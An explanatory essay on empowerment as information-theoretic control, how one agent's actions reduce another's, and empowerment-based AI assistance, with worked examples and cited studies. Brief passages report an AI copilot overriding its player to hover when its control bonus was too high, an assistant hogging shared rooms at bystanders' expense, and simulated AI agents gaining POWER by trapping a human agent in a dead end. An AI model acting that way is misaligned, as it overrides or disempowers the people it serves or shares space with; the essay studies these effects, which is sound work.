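# Rivalrous control: when raising one person's empowerment lowers another's

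## What is empowerment, and what makes it rivalrous?

Suppose a manager hands their calendar to an AI scheduling assistant, and the assistant keeps reserving the office's few meeting rooms and the most convenient hours. The manager can now call almost any meeting at short notice, but the rest of the team has more trouble arranging its own work, though nobody intended this. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives this example of an assistant that helps its user at the expense of bystanders, people who act in the same environment but whom the assistant does not serve. The team has lost some control over what happens next. This loss is hard to describe as the failure of any particular goal, since the team's members may not know yet which meetings they will want next week. Empowerment measures this control in bits, and control is rivalrous when raising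 one person's empowerment can lower another's.

### Measuring control in bits

The measure of empowerment comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. It treats a person's action as the message sent and the later state of the world as the message received. The more an onlooker could work out about the action from its result, the more the action determined the result.

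Mutual information puts a number on this. Write A for the action and S for the later state. The entropy H(S) is the uncertainty about the state before anyone knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A), \qquad H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$$

If someone sets a lamp's switch to "on" half the time and the lamp always matches the switch, the lamp carries one bit of information about the choice. If the wire is cut, it carries none. If a fault reverses the lamp at random 11% of the time, it carries about half a bit.

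Mutual information also depends on a person's habits. Someone who leaves a working switch on 99% of the time transmits only 0.08 bits, because the lamp's state is so predictable. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input, so it depends only on the wiring. The working lamp has a capacity of one bit no matter who uses it.

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel that runs from its next n actions to its own sensor reading n steps later:

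$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a_t,\ldots,a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t,\ldots,A_{t+n-1};\,S_{t+n})$$

Empowerment was proposed as a single measure to use in place of many specific ones, such as money for a person, rank for a chimpanzee, or the number of available moves in the board game Othello. Its originators summarized the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

Empowerment depends on how many different results an agent can produce, not on how many actions it has, because an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result controls nothing. If every sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information is H(S), which is largest when all reachable states are equally likely. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) use this in *Empowerment – an Introduction* to derive that, in a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm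 of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

Empowerment depends a good deal on the horizon n. On an endless grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, which gives 2.32, 3.70 and 5.93 bits. Empowerment also depends on what the agent senses. Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push. When the sensor reading included the box's position, five-step empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent could finish in the same cell with the box in different places. When the reading left the box out, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, although the agent could still push the box.

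Whether two outcomes count as different depends on what is observed. Turning a page with the left hand rather than the right makes no difference if one looks at the page, but it does if one looks at the hands. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who give this example in a companion paper, *Empowerment*, distinguish outcomes by what the agent itself perceives through its sensor. More recent work chooses the sensor to specify which control counts. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) use it to select the parts of the future that an agent seeks to control. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents in the survival game Crafter and counted only control over the inventory, because full control over health would include the ability to make oneself sicker. In an office, the choice of sensor can determine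 whether two colleagues compete at all. If each person's sensor covers only their own desk, control over the meeting rooms doesn't count toward either person's empowerment.

The maximum in the definition makes empowerment a statement about what an agent could do. Effective empowerment is the mutual information under the policy the agent is assumed to follow, with no maximum:

$$E(s) = I(A_0,\ldots,A_{n-1};\,S_n \mid S_0 = s)$$

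Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, illustrate the difference between empowerment and effective empowerment with a hiker on a mountain peak. The hiker could go down by any of many trails, and has that capacity even while sitting still. Effective empowerment is high only if the hiker actually takes different trails on different occasions. For the same actions, horizon and sensor, it cannot exceed empowerment, because empowerment is a maximum over possible behaviours, including the actual one.

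Empowerment and effective empowerment can differ widely. Someone with four working switches who only ever touches one has four bits of empowerment and at most one bit of effective empowerment. A completely predictable person has no effective empowerment, however many options they have. Yang and colleagues illustrate effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, one of whom has a key, and credit the key-holder with more of it even if the key-holder never leaves. That example better fits empowerment, which is the maximum. Researchers still tend to use effective empowerment because they can estimate it from observed behaviour. The choice of measure matters for bystanders. If the manager's assistant takes over a room that the team could have used but never did, the team's empowerment falls but its effective empowerment doesn't change.

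### Why an assistant might maximize control

Helpful machines are usually built to infer what a person wants from what they do, and then help them get it. This fails when people act inconsistently, or when their real goal is not among the candidates the machine considers. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed raising the person's control instead. In their opening illustration, a robot operates four doors, A to D, and a person wants to go through C. A robot that guesses the goal opens B by mistake. A robot that raises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person can't fit through it, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

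Du and colleagues compared goal inference with an empowerment-based assistant on a grid where blocks hemmed in a simulated person on all four sides and the assistant could move the blocks. With two candidate goals, one of them correct, goal inference succeeded every time, in 2.57 steps on average. Its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the pair, and to 50% when every cell was a candidate. In a typical failure, the assistant left a block on the real goal, and the person could only wait beside it, which gave the assistant no further clues. The empowerment assistant always succeeded but took 4.8 steps. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is better when the goal is easy to guess.

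They also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing site. An AI copilot that could not see the site shared the controls. Players landed 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that earned a bonus for the player's control. The bonus measured the spread of the lander's final positions over ten random simulated flights, a rough stand-in for empowerment. When the researchers set the bonus too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which kept many positions within reach but meant the lander never landed.

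In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) switched to effective empowerment and tackled larger problems. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, their assistant and a simulated cook scored 91, against 39 with an assistant that inferred the cook's reward. An assistant that moved at random scored 69, so the reward-inference baseline was weak. They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, the square root of the person's effective empowerment is at most a constant times the average reward the person obtains, so high effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of reward. The proof requires that the person can reach every state and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Real people's goals are surely less evenly spread. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues show that when the likely tasks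 are unevenly spread, a highly empowered position may not help at all with the task that comes up.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) have since applied the idea to language models. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, they trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. The training target was the longest continuation that another language model rated as likely enough. In a study, 18 programmers preferred the assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.

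Measuring empowerment without reference to a person's goals can lead an assistant to serve them poorly. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximizing empowerment can prefer an interface with broad influence over things the person does not care about to one through which the person could attain every goal they might have. Myers and colleagues give an everyday example: a couple who have a child give up many possible holidays, and nobody wants an assistant that talks them out of having one. They also note that their method assumes a single human and that anyone who uses it has to decide whom to empower, which is trivial when only one person is present.

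### Two people, four switches and eight rooms

If two people, Ana and Ben, share an environment, their control is rivalrous when some change raises one person's empowerment and lowers the other's. In the special case of constant-sum control, their empowerments always add up to the same total, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

Four on–off switches each control one lamp, and Ana and Ben divide the switches between them. With k switches, Ana can produce 2^k patterns of light, so she has k bits of empowerment and Ben has 4 − k. Moving one switch from Ben to Ana gives her one bit and takes one from him, so control is constant-sum. Ana's empowerment is the same whether her sensor covers all the lamps or only hers, because she can tell her lamps from Ben's and his choices do not obscure the effect of hers.

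Ana and Ben now divide eight rooms between them. Each can walk into any of their own rooms but none of the other's, and each has a sensor that registers which room they are in. If Ana has k rooms, her empowerment is log₂ k bits and Ben's is log₂(8 − k) bits.

| Ana's rooms | Ben's rooms | Ana's empowerment (bits) | Ben's empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 2.81 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 2.58 |
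| 3 | 5 | 1.58 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Beyond the even split, the figures repeat with the names swapped. The rooms are constant-sum, because there are always eight, but the bits are not. If Ana has one room and Ben gives her one of his seven, she gains one bit and he loses 0.22. An extra switch always adds one bit, because it doubles the number of patterns its owner can produce, whereas an extra room adds fewer bits the more rooms its owner already has. Control is rivalrous in both examples, but an assistant that simply added up the two people's bits would have a reason to prefer one division of the rooms to another and no such reason with the switches.

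Meeting rooms can behave either way. Someone who needs a single place to talk has k alternatives when k rooms are free. A manager who can book or release each of k rooms separately, and who counts the whole booking sheet as the outcome, can produce 2^k different sheets, which gives k bits of empowerment. The rooms are the same in both cases, so the physical resource alone does not determine how much control one person loses when another gains. People can also reduce each other's control without any resource changing hands, as the next section discusses.

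### Opposed goals, scarce resources and rivalrous control

Rivalrous control is different from a conflict of aims, and either can occur without the other. Two football fans watching the same match in separate houses want opposite results, but neither can affect the score, so they have no control to compete over. Two firefighters with one hose want the same fire out, but whoever holds the hose decides where the water goes, so passing it over moves control from one to the other.

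A scarce thing makes control rivalrous only when having it increases the range of outcomes a person can bring about. If an office has one sunny desk and the desks are otherwise alike, changing who sits there changes who is comfortable, but both people can still bring about as many outcomes as before.

A narrow doorway can make empowerment rivalrous. If Ana is going to the kitchen and Ben to the garden, their goals are compatible, and each would be glad to see the other arrive. But while Ana stands in the doorway, Ben can reach fewer places in the next few seconds. Over an hour he loses almost nothing, because he can wait for her to move, so the amount of rivalry depends on the time horizon.

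Experiments with simulated agents also show that control can be rivalrous when goals are unrelated. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, placed two agents in a maze of 31 cells and drew their goals independently at random. Harris measured control by POWER, which for a single agent is the best expected reward it can attain, averaged over the goals it might have. For two agents, Harris used the reward each could expect from its learned behaviour, averaged over the goals the pair might have. One agent learned alone and then kept its behaviour fixed, while the other learned in response, so only the second agent's behaviour was the best available to it once they shared the maze. Across the 961 combinations of positions, the two agents' POWER was negatively correlated. When Harris forbade them to occupy the same cell and gave them a long planning horizon, the second agent's POWER was highest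 exactly where it could trap the first in a dead-end corridor. With a short horizon, forbidding shared cells made the correlation less negative, because both agents did badly next to each other and gained by keeping apart. Each agent's reward depended on both agents' positions, so either one's move could change the other's reward even when they could pass through each other. This builds in some of the rivalry, and Harris describes the results as existence proofs from a handful of examples.

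## How do one person's actions reduce another's channel capacity?

Many staircases have a lamp with a switch at the bottom and another at the top, and flipping either one changes the lamp. If Ana uses the bottom switch and Ben leaves the top one alone, she decides whether the lamp is on and has one bit of empowerment. If Ben flips the top switch at random 11% of the time, she has about half a bit, exactly as if a fault reversed the lamp that often. If he flips it at random half the time, she has none. Her switch still changes the lamp every time she uses it, but nobody could work out her choice by looking at the lamp, because the result depends just as much on Ben's choice.

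Interference is the part of a person's future that other people's actions determine and that the person experiences as noise. Interference and the loss of a room both reduce mutual information, H(S) − H(S | A), but through different terms. If Ben takes over one of Ana's rooms, H(S) falls because she can reach fewer states. If he flips the staircase switch, H(S | A) rises because knowing what Ana did leaves more uncertainty about the lamp. What counts as noise also depends on what Ana knows. If she can see the position of Ben's switch before she chooses, she regains her full bit, however erratically he flips it.

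### Two agents in one environment

*Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) analyses the logic of the staircase lamp and several other ways two agents can affect a shared world. Both agents act at once, their actions together determine the next state, and both see all of that state. Information theorists call this a multiple-access channel, which has several senders and one receiver. The staircase lamp can carry one bit in total. An agreement between the agents cannot raise that total, but it can give them more ways to divide it. If Ben leaves his switch alone on even days and Ana leaves hers alone on odd days, each has full control half the time.

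In other arrangements, the agents can raise the total by coordinating. Suppose the lamp is off when both switches are off, dim when one is on and bright when both are on. If Ana and Ben choose independently, the lamp carries at most 1.5 bits about their two choices, because "dim" comes up too often. If they correlate their choices so that all three levels are equally likely, it carries 1.58 bits. Capdepuy and colleagues sampled a space of about 1.5 million small channels and found none in which coordination more than doubled the total. They also proved that the gain disappears if one doesn't count information already in the shared plan, so coordination does not let the pair put more new information into the world.

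Physical obstruction does not always cause interference. Capdepuy and colleagues placed two agents on a line of tiles, where they could not occupy the same tile. When each could only step left or right, the pair had 2 bits in total, even if they started side by side and bumped into each other. A blocked move has its own recognizable result, so an onlooker who sees both positions can still tell what each agent tried to do. Obstruction did reduce the total once the agents could also stand still. With two empty tiles between them, they had nine distinguishable pairs of moves, or 3.17 bits. Side by side, the nine pairs led to only six outcomes, and the total fell to 2.5 bits without coordination and 2.58 with it. These totals are for the pair over a single step, so they don't show how the loss divides between the two.

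In an earlier paper, *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv varied the number of agents on a grid and found that the agents' individual empowerment peaked at an intermediate density. In a nearly full grid the agents could hardly move. In a nearly empty one they had little empowerment because their sensors registered only how many neighbours were nearby, and an agent with no neighbours gets the same reading whatever it does. The low empowerment in the nearly empty grid therefore doesn't show that people gain control by having others around.

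A companion experiment with two agents on an 8-by-8 grid has a similar weakness. Capdepuy and colleagues found that the agents gained empowerment only if they could collide and could partly sense each other's position. The researchers computed empowerment for an agent that does not know where it starts, on a grid whose edges wrap around. Such an agent is equally likely to end up anywhere whichever way it steps, so without collisions its moves carry no information. The gains from interaction were also tiny, all below 0.02 bits. The experiments show that other agents can raise an agent's empowerment as well as lower it, but they are weak evidence that crowding helps people who know where they are.

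### Two people and one temperature

The multiple-access channel has one receiver for all senders. Shah and colleagues study each agent's control over its own future, so they give each agent its own receiver. In their model, an agent's actions send a signal to its own future state, and other agents' actions add noise to that signal. Engineers call this an interference channel and use it to model radio links and telephone lines that interfere with one another.

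The arithmetic is easiest with a single number. Suppose Ana and Ben share a room and each has a dial that nudges the temperature up or down. The later temperature is the sum of her adjustment, his adjustment and some random drift. Write P₁ and P₂ for the average squared size of their adjustments, which engineers call power, and N for the power of the drift. If all three follow bell curves and Ana cannot tell what Ben is doing, her empowerment is

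$$E_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{P_1}{N + P_2}\right)$$

and Ben's is the same with the subscripts swapped. His power appears in the denominator, next to the drift, because to Ana the two are indistinguishable.

Suppose the drift has power 1 and each person has power up to 15. If Ben leaves his dial alone, Ana's channel capacity is ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits, about as much control as choosing among four clearly different temperatures. If both use their dials fully, each has a capacity of 0.48 bits.

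| Ben's power | Ana's empowerment (bits) | Ben's empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The first unit of Ben's signal power lowers Ana's empowerment by 0.46 bits and raises his by only 0.04. It doubles the noise in her channel, but his own signal is faint compared with her much larger adjustments. Later units reduce her empowerment less because her channel is already noisy. So a person who makes small adjustments to a shared control can greatly reduce someone else's empowerment while gaining very little.

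Ana and Ben would do better to take turns. If each leaves the dial alone while the other uses it, each has 2 bits half the time, or 1 bit on average. This assumes that the power cap of 15 applies in every time slot. If they can save power during idle slots and use 30 on their turns, each averages 1.24 bits. *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel* (Leshem and Zehavi, 2009) gives the formula for this average, for radio users who divide a band.

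Taking turns helps only when the interference is strong enough. Suppose Ana and Ben have separate rooms with a thin wall between them, and only a tenth of the power of each person's adjustments reaches the other room. Acting at the same time then gives each of them 1.40 bits, more than they would get by taking turns. With the cap of 15 in every slot, taking turns is better only when more than about 27% of the power leaks through.

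The formula also assumes that Ana doesn't try to work out what Ben is doing. Etkin, Tse and Wang (2008), in *Gaussian Interference Channel Capacity to Within One Bit*, showed that treating the other sender as noise is close to optimal only when the interference is quite weak. When it is stronger, a receiver does better by decoding part or all of the other message and subtracting it. Very strong interference does not reduce capacity at all, because the receiver can decode the other message exactly and remove it. When the two signals arrive equally strong, as they do in the shared room, decoding gives each person at most 1.24 bits, the same as taking turns with saved power. Radio receivers can decode an interfering message because they have the sender's code. Ana has no such code for Ben's habits, so the noise assumption is probably close to right for colleagues who cannot see each other's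 dials, but it is too pessimistic for colleagues who talk to each other.

### From a dial to a moving body

A body has many joints and moves over many time steps, and each push can affect several parts of the future. Shah and colleagues start from a method for one agent by Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, and extend it to several. They first simulate what would happen if nobody did anything. Then they calculate how far each agent's future state would shift in response to a small push by each agent at each moment. For two agents, the results form a matrix with four blocks:

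$$\mathbf{F} = \begin{pmatrix} F_{11} & F_{12} \\ F_{21} & F_{22} \end{pmatrix}$$

F₁₁ is the sensitivity of Ana's future to her own actions, and F₁₂ is its sensitivity to Ben's. If F₁₂ and F₂₁ are both zero, neither person can interfere with the other.

Ana's sensor is also a matrix, C₁. Her possible actions have a covariance matrix S₁, which describes how large her pushes tend to be and how they go together over time, and a power limit caps their total size. The noise she faces is her sensor's own noise, S_z, plus whatever Ben's possible actions add:

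$$\Sigma_1 = S_z + C_1F_{12}\,S_2\,F_{12}^{\top}C_1^{\top}$$

Her empowerment compares the total variation in what she senses with the part that is noise:

$$E_1 = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\left|\,C_1F_{11}\,S_1\,F_{11}^{\top}C_1^{\top} + \Sigma_1\right|}{\left|\Sigma_1\right|}$$

The vertical bars denote determinants, which measure the volume of a spread in several dimensions. The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. If every matrix is a single number and the sensitivities are 1, this formula reduces to the one for the shared room.

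Replacing the real dynamics with sensitivities makes the calculation feasible, but the result is accurate only for small actions around the path the system would take by itself. A locked door or a collision changes the outcome abruptly, and a linear approximation can miss that change entirely. Ana blocking Ben in the narrow doorway would be a hard case for this method, as would Capdepuy and colleagues' agents on their line of tiles. The method also assumes that actions follow a bell curve, which suits pushes and torques better than a choice between two buttons.

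### How iterative water-filling works

Ana's empowerment depends on Ben's plan, S₂, and his depends on her plan, so neither can be computed alone. Shah and colleagues solve for both together by iterative water-filling. *Distributed Multiuser Power Control for Digital Subscriber Lines* (Yu, Ginis and Cioffi, 2002) introduced this method for broadband over telephone wires, where lines in the same bundle interfere with one another.

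Water-filling is the best way for a single sender to spread limited power over several channels with different amounts of noise. It works like pouring water into a tank with an uneven floor, where the height of the floor is the noise in each channel and the depth of the water is the power that channel gets. Quieter channels get more power, and very noisy ones may get none. With 15 units of power and noise levels of 1 and 7, the water's surface settles at a height of 11.5, so the quiet channel gets 10.5 units and the noisy one gets 4.5.

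With several senders, each one repeats this in turn:

1. Every agent starts with some plan within its power limit.
2. The first agent adds up the noise that everyone else's current plans would cause it, and water-fills against the total.
3. The next agent does the same, using the first agent's new plan, and so on through the group.
4. The agents go round again until nobody's plan changes by more than a small tolerance.

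Suppose Ana and Ben have adjoining rooms and each can vary the warmth and brightness of their own. Each has 15 units of power to divide between the two, the background noise is 1 in both, and 40% of the power of each person's adjustments leaks through the wall. To avoid interfering with each other, Ana starts by using only warmth and Ben only brightness.

| Step | Ana's power (warmth / brightness) | Ben's power (warmth / brightness) | Ana's bits | Ben's bits |
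|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 / 0 | 0 / 15 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Ana updates | 10.5 / 4.5 | 0 / 15 | 2.12 | 1.33 |
| Ben updates | 10.5 / 4.5 | 6.3 / 8.7 | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| Ana updates | 7.98 / 7.02 | 6.3 / 8.7 | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| Final state | 7.5 / 7.5 | 7.5 / 7.5 | 1.52 | 1.52 |

Ana gains a little by spreading into brightness, and Ben loses a lot. He responds by spreading into warmth, and after a few rounds both divide their power evenly. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing plans alone, but both are worse off than when they started. Leshem and Zehavi analyse this two-channel game and find that, over a middle range of leaks, it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each act in their own interest and both end up worse off. With the powers used here, the even split is better for both if the leak is below 20%, and the considerate division is better if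 it is above. A group's empowerment at equilibrium can therefore be well below what its members could have if they avoided interfering with one another.

The process settles in this example because each update passes on only 40% of the previous deviation. *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control* (Wang, 2025) shows that if the interference between users is weak enough compared with their own signals and the noise, there is only one equilibrium and the updates reach it from any starting point. Shah and colleagues rely on this paper's conditions. With strong interference, the updates can cycle without settling. Leshem and Zehavi describe three senders in a triangle, where each sender's interference with the next is twice as strong as the next one's own signal. An equilibrium exists in which each sender puts two thirds of its power in one channel and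 a third in the other, but the updates never reach it because each sender keeps moving its power away from that of the sender before it.

When the channels are matrices, as they are for agents with many actions, *The MIMO Iterative Waterfilling Algorithm (2008)* proves convergence under stricter conditions if a receiver picks up more signals than the sender can control independently. Shah and colleagues' two experiments don't depend on these conditions, because each agent senses a single angle. An agent's best plan is therefore to put all its power into the pattern of pushes that moves that angle most, whatever the others are doing, so the plans settle after one round.

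Yu and colleagues' work on telephone lines illustrates how much capacity interference can remove. In a simulation of eight lines, the first to set its power reached 32 megabits per second while alone in the bundle, but its rate fell as the others joined. The rates settled after each line had updated its power twice. In another layout, a line from a transmitter near customers' homes shared a bundle with a line from the distant exchange. The line from the exchange did not work at all without power control, but with it both lines could carry 1.4 megabits per second.

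### Who counts as noise?

Iterative water-filling uses the agents' plans only to score a state by how much each agent could do from there, and the agents do not carry these plans out. When they move, each assumes that the others will do nothing in that step and picks the action that most raises its own score, or the score of another agent it is built to help. Ben's ability to disturb Ana therefore counts as noise in her empowerment, even if he never touches his dial.

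Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure a robot's effect on a person's control by averaging over what the robot does under its actual policy, so a robot that reliably keeps still adds no noise. They also let the person watch the state and adjust along the way, whereas Shah and colleagues fix the whole sequence of actions in advance. Someone who sees the room getting too warm can turn the dial back, so a fixed sequence probably overstates how much control people lose to interference when they can react.

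### Linked pendulums

Shah and colleagues first tried their method on two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge and an elastic tendon joining the tips. Each agent controlled one motor and sensed only the angle of its own pendulum, looking 1.3 seconds ahead. An upright pendulum gives its agent a lot of control, because a slight push determines which way it falls and the fall magnifies the difference. The researchers varied each motor's maximum torque and recorded which pendulums ended up within one radian of vertical.

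Two agents each controlled a pendulum, with a tendon connecting the two, and each agent maximized its own empowerment. When one motor was much stronger, the stronger agent tended to swing its pendulum upright and keep it there, while the tendon held the weaker agent's pendulum down. When the motors were of similar strength, both pendulums could reach upright together. Each agent then had high empowerment, though generally less than a dominant agent had when only its pendulum was upright. Below a torque of about 0.5, neither pendulum reached upright. The agents had no built-in reason to compete, so the dominance came from the tendon and the difference in strength.

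The researchers then had the right-hand agent maximize the left-hand agent's empowerment while the left one went on maximizing its own. The left pendulum reached upright over a much wider range of torques, including some at which it could not when each agent maximized its own empowerment. The stronger the right agent's motor, the weaker the left agent could be and still succeed. So a strong neighbour connected by the same tendon can prevent an agent from reaching upright or help it do so, depending on whose empowerment the neighbour maximizes. The experiment covers one mechanical system with two agents, and the torque at which dominance gives way to joint success applies only to that system.

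### Flocks and the choice of sensor

In their other experiment, Shah and colleagues simulated a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn towards the average heading of their neighbours. Under this rule alone, the flock soon moved in one direction, and the agents' average empowerment fell steadily as it did so. When each agent also controlled its own turning to maximize its own empowerment, the agents kept much more of it. The flock then formed a band with two streams travelling in opposite directions, and never settled into a single direction.

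Consensus probably reduces an agent's control because its neighbours keep pulling its heading back towards theirs. If everyone nearby is heading north, an agent that turns east soon drifts north again, so the turn has little effect on its heading a moment later. Here the neighbours' tendency to align reduces the agent's control, as does the noise from their choices. Most of the influence is local, with the average sensitivity of one agent's heading to another's actions about 700 times smaller in the second-nearest band of distances than in the nearest.

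In a flock of 100 agents, Shah and colleagues made one the leader and had all 100 maximize the leader's empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose, and the other 99 lined up with one another while the leader travelled against them. The researchers describe this as the group giving up its freedom of direction so that one member can differ from it.

These results depend on what the agents sense. Each agent sensed only its own heading, so the only control that counted was its ability to turn. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with a 2019 simulation by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents tried to keep open as many different future views of their neighbours as they could, and stayed together and aligned. The two studies also differ in method, so the sensor may not fully explain the different results, but changing what counts as the future can plausibly lead an agent to seek out neighbours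 that would otherwise interfere with it. An agent that cared about reaching a particular place, or about staying near the others, might lose nothing when the flock agrees on a direction.

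## Is control a fixed quantity that can only be divided?

Ana and Ben have a total of four bits of empowerment no matter how they divide the four switches. In the eight-room example, their total ranges from 2.81 to 4 bits, and in the staircase example, either of them can eliminate the other's control without gaining any. So total empowerment is not conserved in general. A related measure, POWER, adds up to a constant under certain conditions, and the philosopher Hillel Steiner argued that the total amount of personal freedom in a society never changes. Both claims rest on assumptions that can be tested with small examples.

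### A theorem about opposed rewards

For an agent acting alone, whose reward function r comes from a distribution D of possible goals, POWER is the average of the best reward it can attain:

$$\text{POWER} = \mathbb{E}_{r\sim D}\Big[\max_a r(a)\Big]$$

When several people act, the best attainable reward depends on what the others do. A member of a project team can get almost anything if the teammates carry out every request, and almost nothing if they sabotage the work. In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos, mentored by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, handled this by taking everyone else's behaviour as given. In this model, a Bayesian game, each player learns its own goal, t, and then all the players choose their actions at the same time. Player i's POWER is

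$$\text{POWER}_i(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\Big]$$

where f is the reward that player i can expect from action a if the others keep to their strategies, σ₋ᵢ.

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c. Stavrianos and Turner proved that in such a game the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium. A player's best available reward cannot be lower than the reward its actual strategy earns, and the rewards actually earned add up to c. Any excess over c is therefore the sum of what each player could gain by changing only its own strategy. At a Nash equilibrium no player can gain this way, so the excess is zero.

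Chess between two beginners shows how the players' total POWER can exceed what they can jointly win. Only one of them can win, but either could win by playing perfectly against the other's blunders, so both have the POWER of a winner. Two perfect players make no blunders for the other to exploit, so the excess disappears.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, Ana and Ben each show a coin. Ana wins 1 from Ben if the coins match, and Ben wins 1 from Ana if they differ, so their rewards always add up to zero. Each player has only one possible goal, so calculating POWER requires no averaging over goals. If Ben shows heads with probability q, Ana's best choice earns her |2q − 1| on average, which is 0 if he shows heads half the time and 1 if he always does. Ben's POWER depends in the same way on how often Ana shows heads.

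Empowerment behaves similarly if each player senses only whether the coins match. The game then works like the staircase lamp with a switch at each end, and Ana's empowerment is one bit minus the entropy of Ben's coin.

| Ana's coin | Ben's coin | Total POWER | Total empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair toss | Fair toss | 0 | 0 |
| Fair toss | Heads 75% of the time | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Fair toss | Always heads | 1 | 1 |
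| Always heads | Heads 75% of the time | 1.5 | 1.19 |
| Always heads | Always heads | 2 | 2 |

Both totals are zero at the only equilibrium, where both players toss fairly. If one player becomes predictable, the other gains full control over the result. If both become predictable, each could decide the result alone as long as the other kept playing the same way, and both totals reach 2 even though only one player can win.

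Stavrianos suggests that total POWER tends to fall as players improve, because their opponents have fewer mistakes to exploit. That is true only if improving means becoming harder to exploit. When Ben shows heads 75% of the time and Ana tosses fairly, she can raise her winnings from 0 to 0.5 by always showing heads. But then Ben could win every round by switching to tails, so her better response raises total POWER from 0.5 to 1.5.

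The match between POWER and empowerment also depends on the symmetry of the game. Suppose Ana now wins 3 from Ben when both coins show heads. At equilibrium, each player shows heads a third of the time, and Ana wins an average of one third of a unit per round from Ben. Ana's POWER is one third and Ben's is minus one third, so the total is still zero. But because neither coin is fair any more, each player has 0.08 bits of empowerment over whether the coins match, for a total of 0.16 bits. The theorem is about rewards, so it doesn't keep total empowerment constant. If the players' sensors registered both coins instead, each player would have one bit whatever the other did.

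Opposed rewards matter because they determine which behaviour is an equilibrium. Suppose both players want the coins to match. The formula for POWER and the totals in the table stay the same, but both players always showing heads is now an equilibrium, with a total of 2. Two fair tosses are still an equilibrium, with a total of zero, because neither player can do better against a fair coin. Stavrianos suspects that players with identical rewards each get the POWER they would have in the best case, which is true if they coordinate but not if they both toss fair coins.

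One commenter on the post objected that the theorem only formalizes the obvious point that when someone plays a zero-sum game better, the others have less room to get what they want. Turner replied that the result had not been obvious beforehand. Turner had expected total POWER to be constant however the players behaved, and at first did not believe the theorem. The commenter was somewhat more enthusiastic after rereading the proof. Another commenter disliked the implication that total POWER is largest when everyone plays badly, and suggested counting only each player's share of the constant. Someone replied that this would be misleading because it would make a varying quantity look fixed.

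The proof is simple, as the first reader said, but the theorem corrects a natural mistake. Opposed goals make POWER constant-sum only if everyone is also taking every gain available. Turner has since added a warning to the post that treating reward functions as an AI system's goals is a misconception about how training works. This limits what the theorem implies about trained systems, but the theorem is still correct.

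### Competition between agents with unrelated goals

In the maze experiments in *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022), the two agents had unrelated goals rather than opposite ones. Each agent's rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent representing a human learned first, while the agent representing an AI moved at random.

Harris and Suo compared the two agents' POWER across all the positions they could occupy. In one comparison, the agents valued a reward one step later at 10% of an immediate one, and in the other, at 99%.

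| Planning horizon | Correlation if agents can share a cell | Correlation if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Short (10%) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (99%) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative. Forbidding the agents to share a cell weakened the conflict between short-sighted agents but strengthened it between far-sighted ones. The AI's advantage from trapping the human in a dead end appeared quite suddenly as the horizon lengthened, somewhere above a value of 90% per step.

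The agents competed even though they could walk through each other. In one comparison with short-sighted agents, the human stood in the same place both times, but its POWER was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction, where the AI had more ways to go. This is probably because the human's reward depends on where both agents end up, and the human doesn't know where the AI will go, so it can only choose the move with the best average reward.

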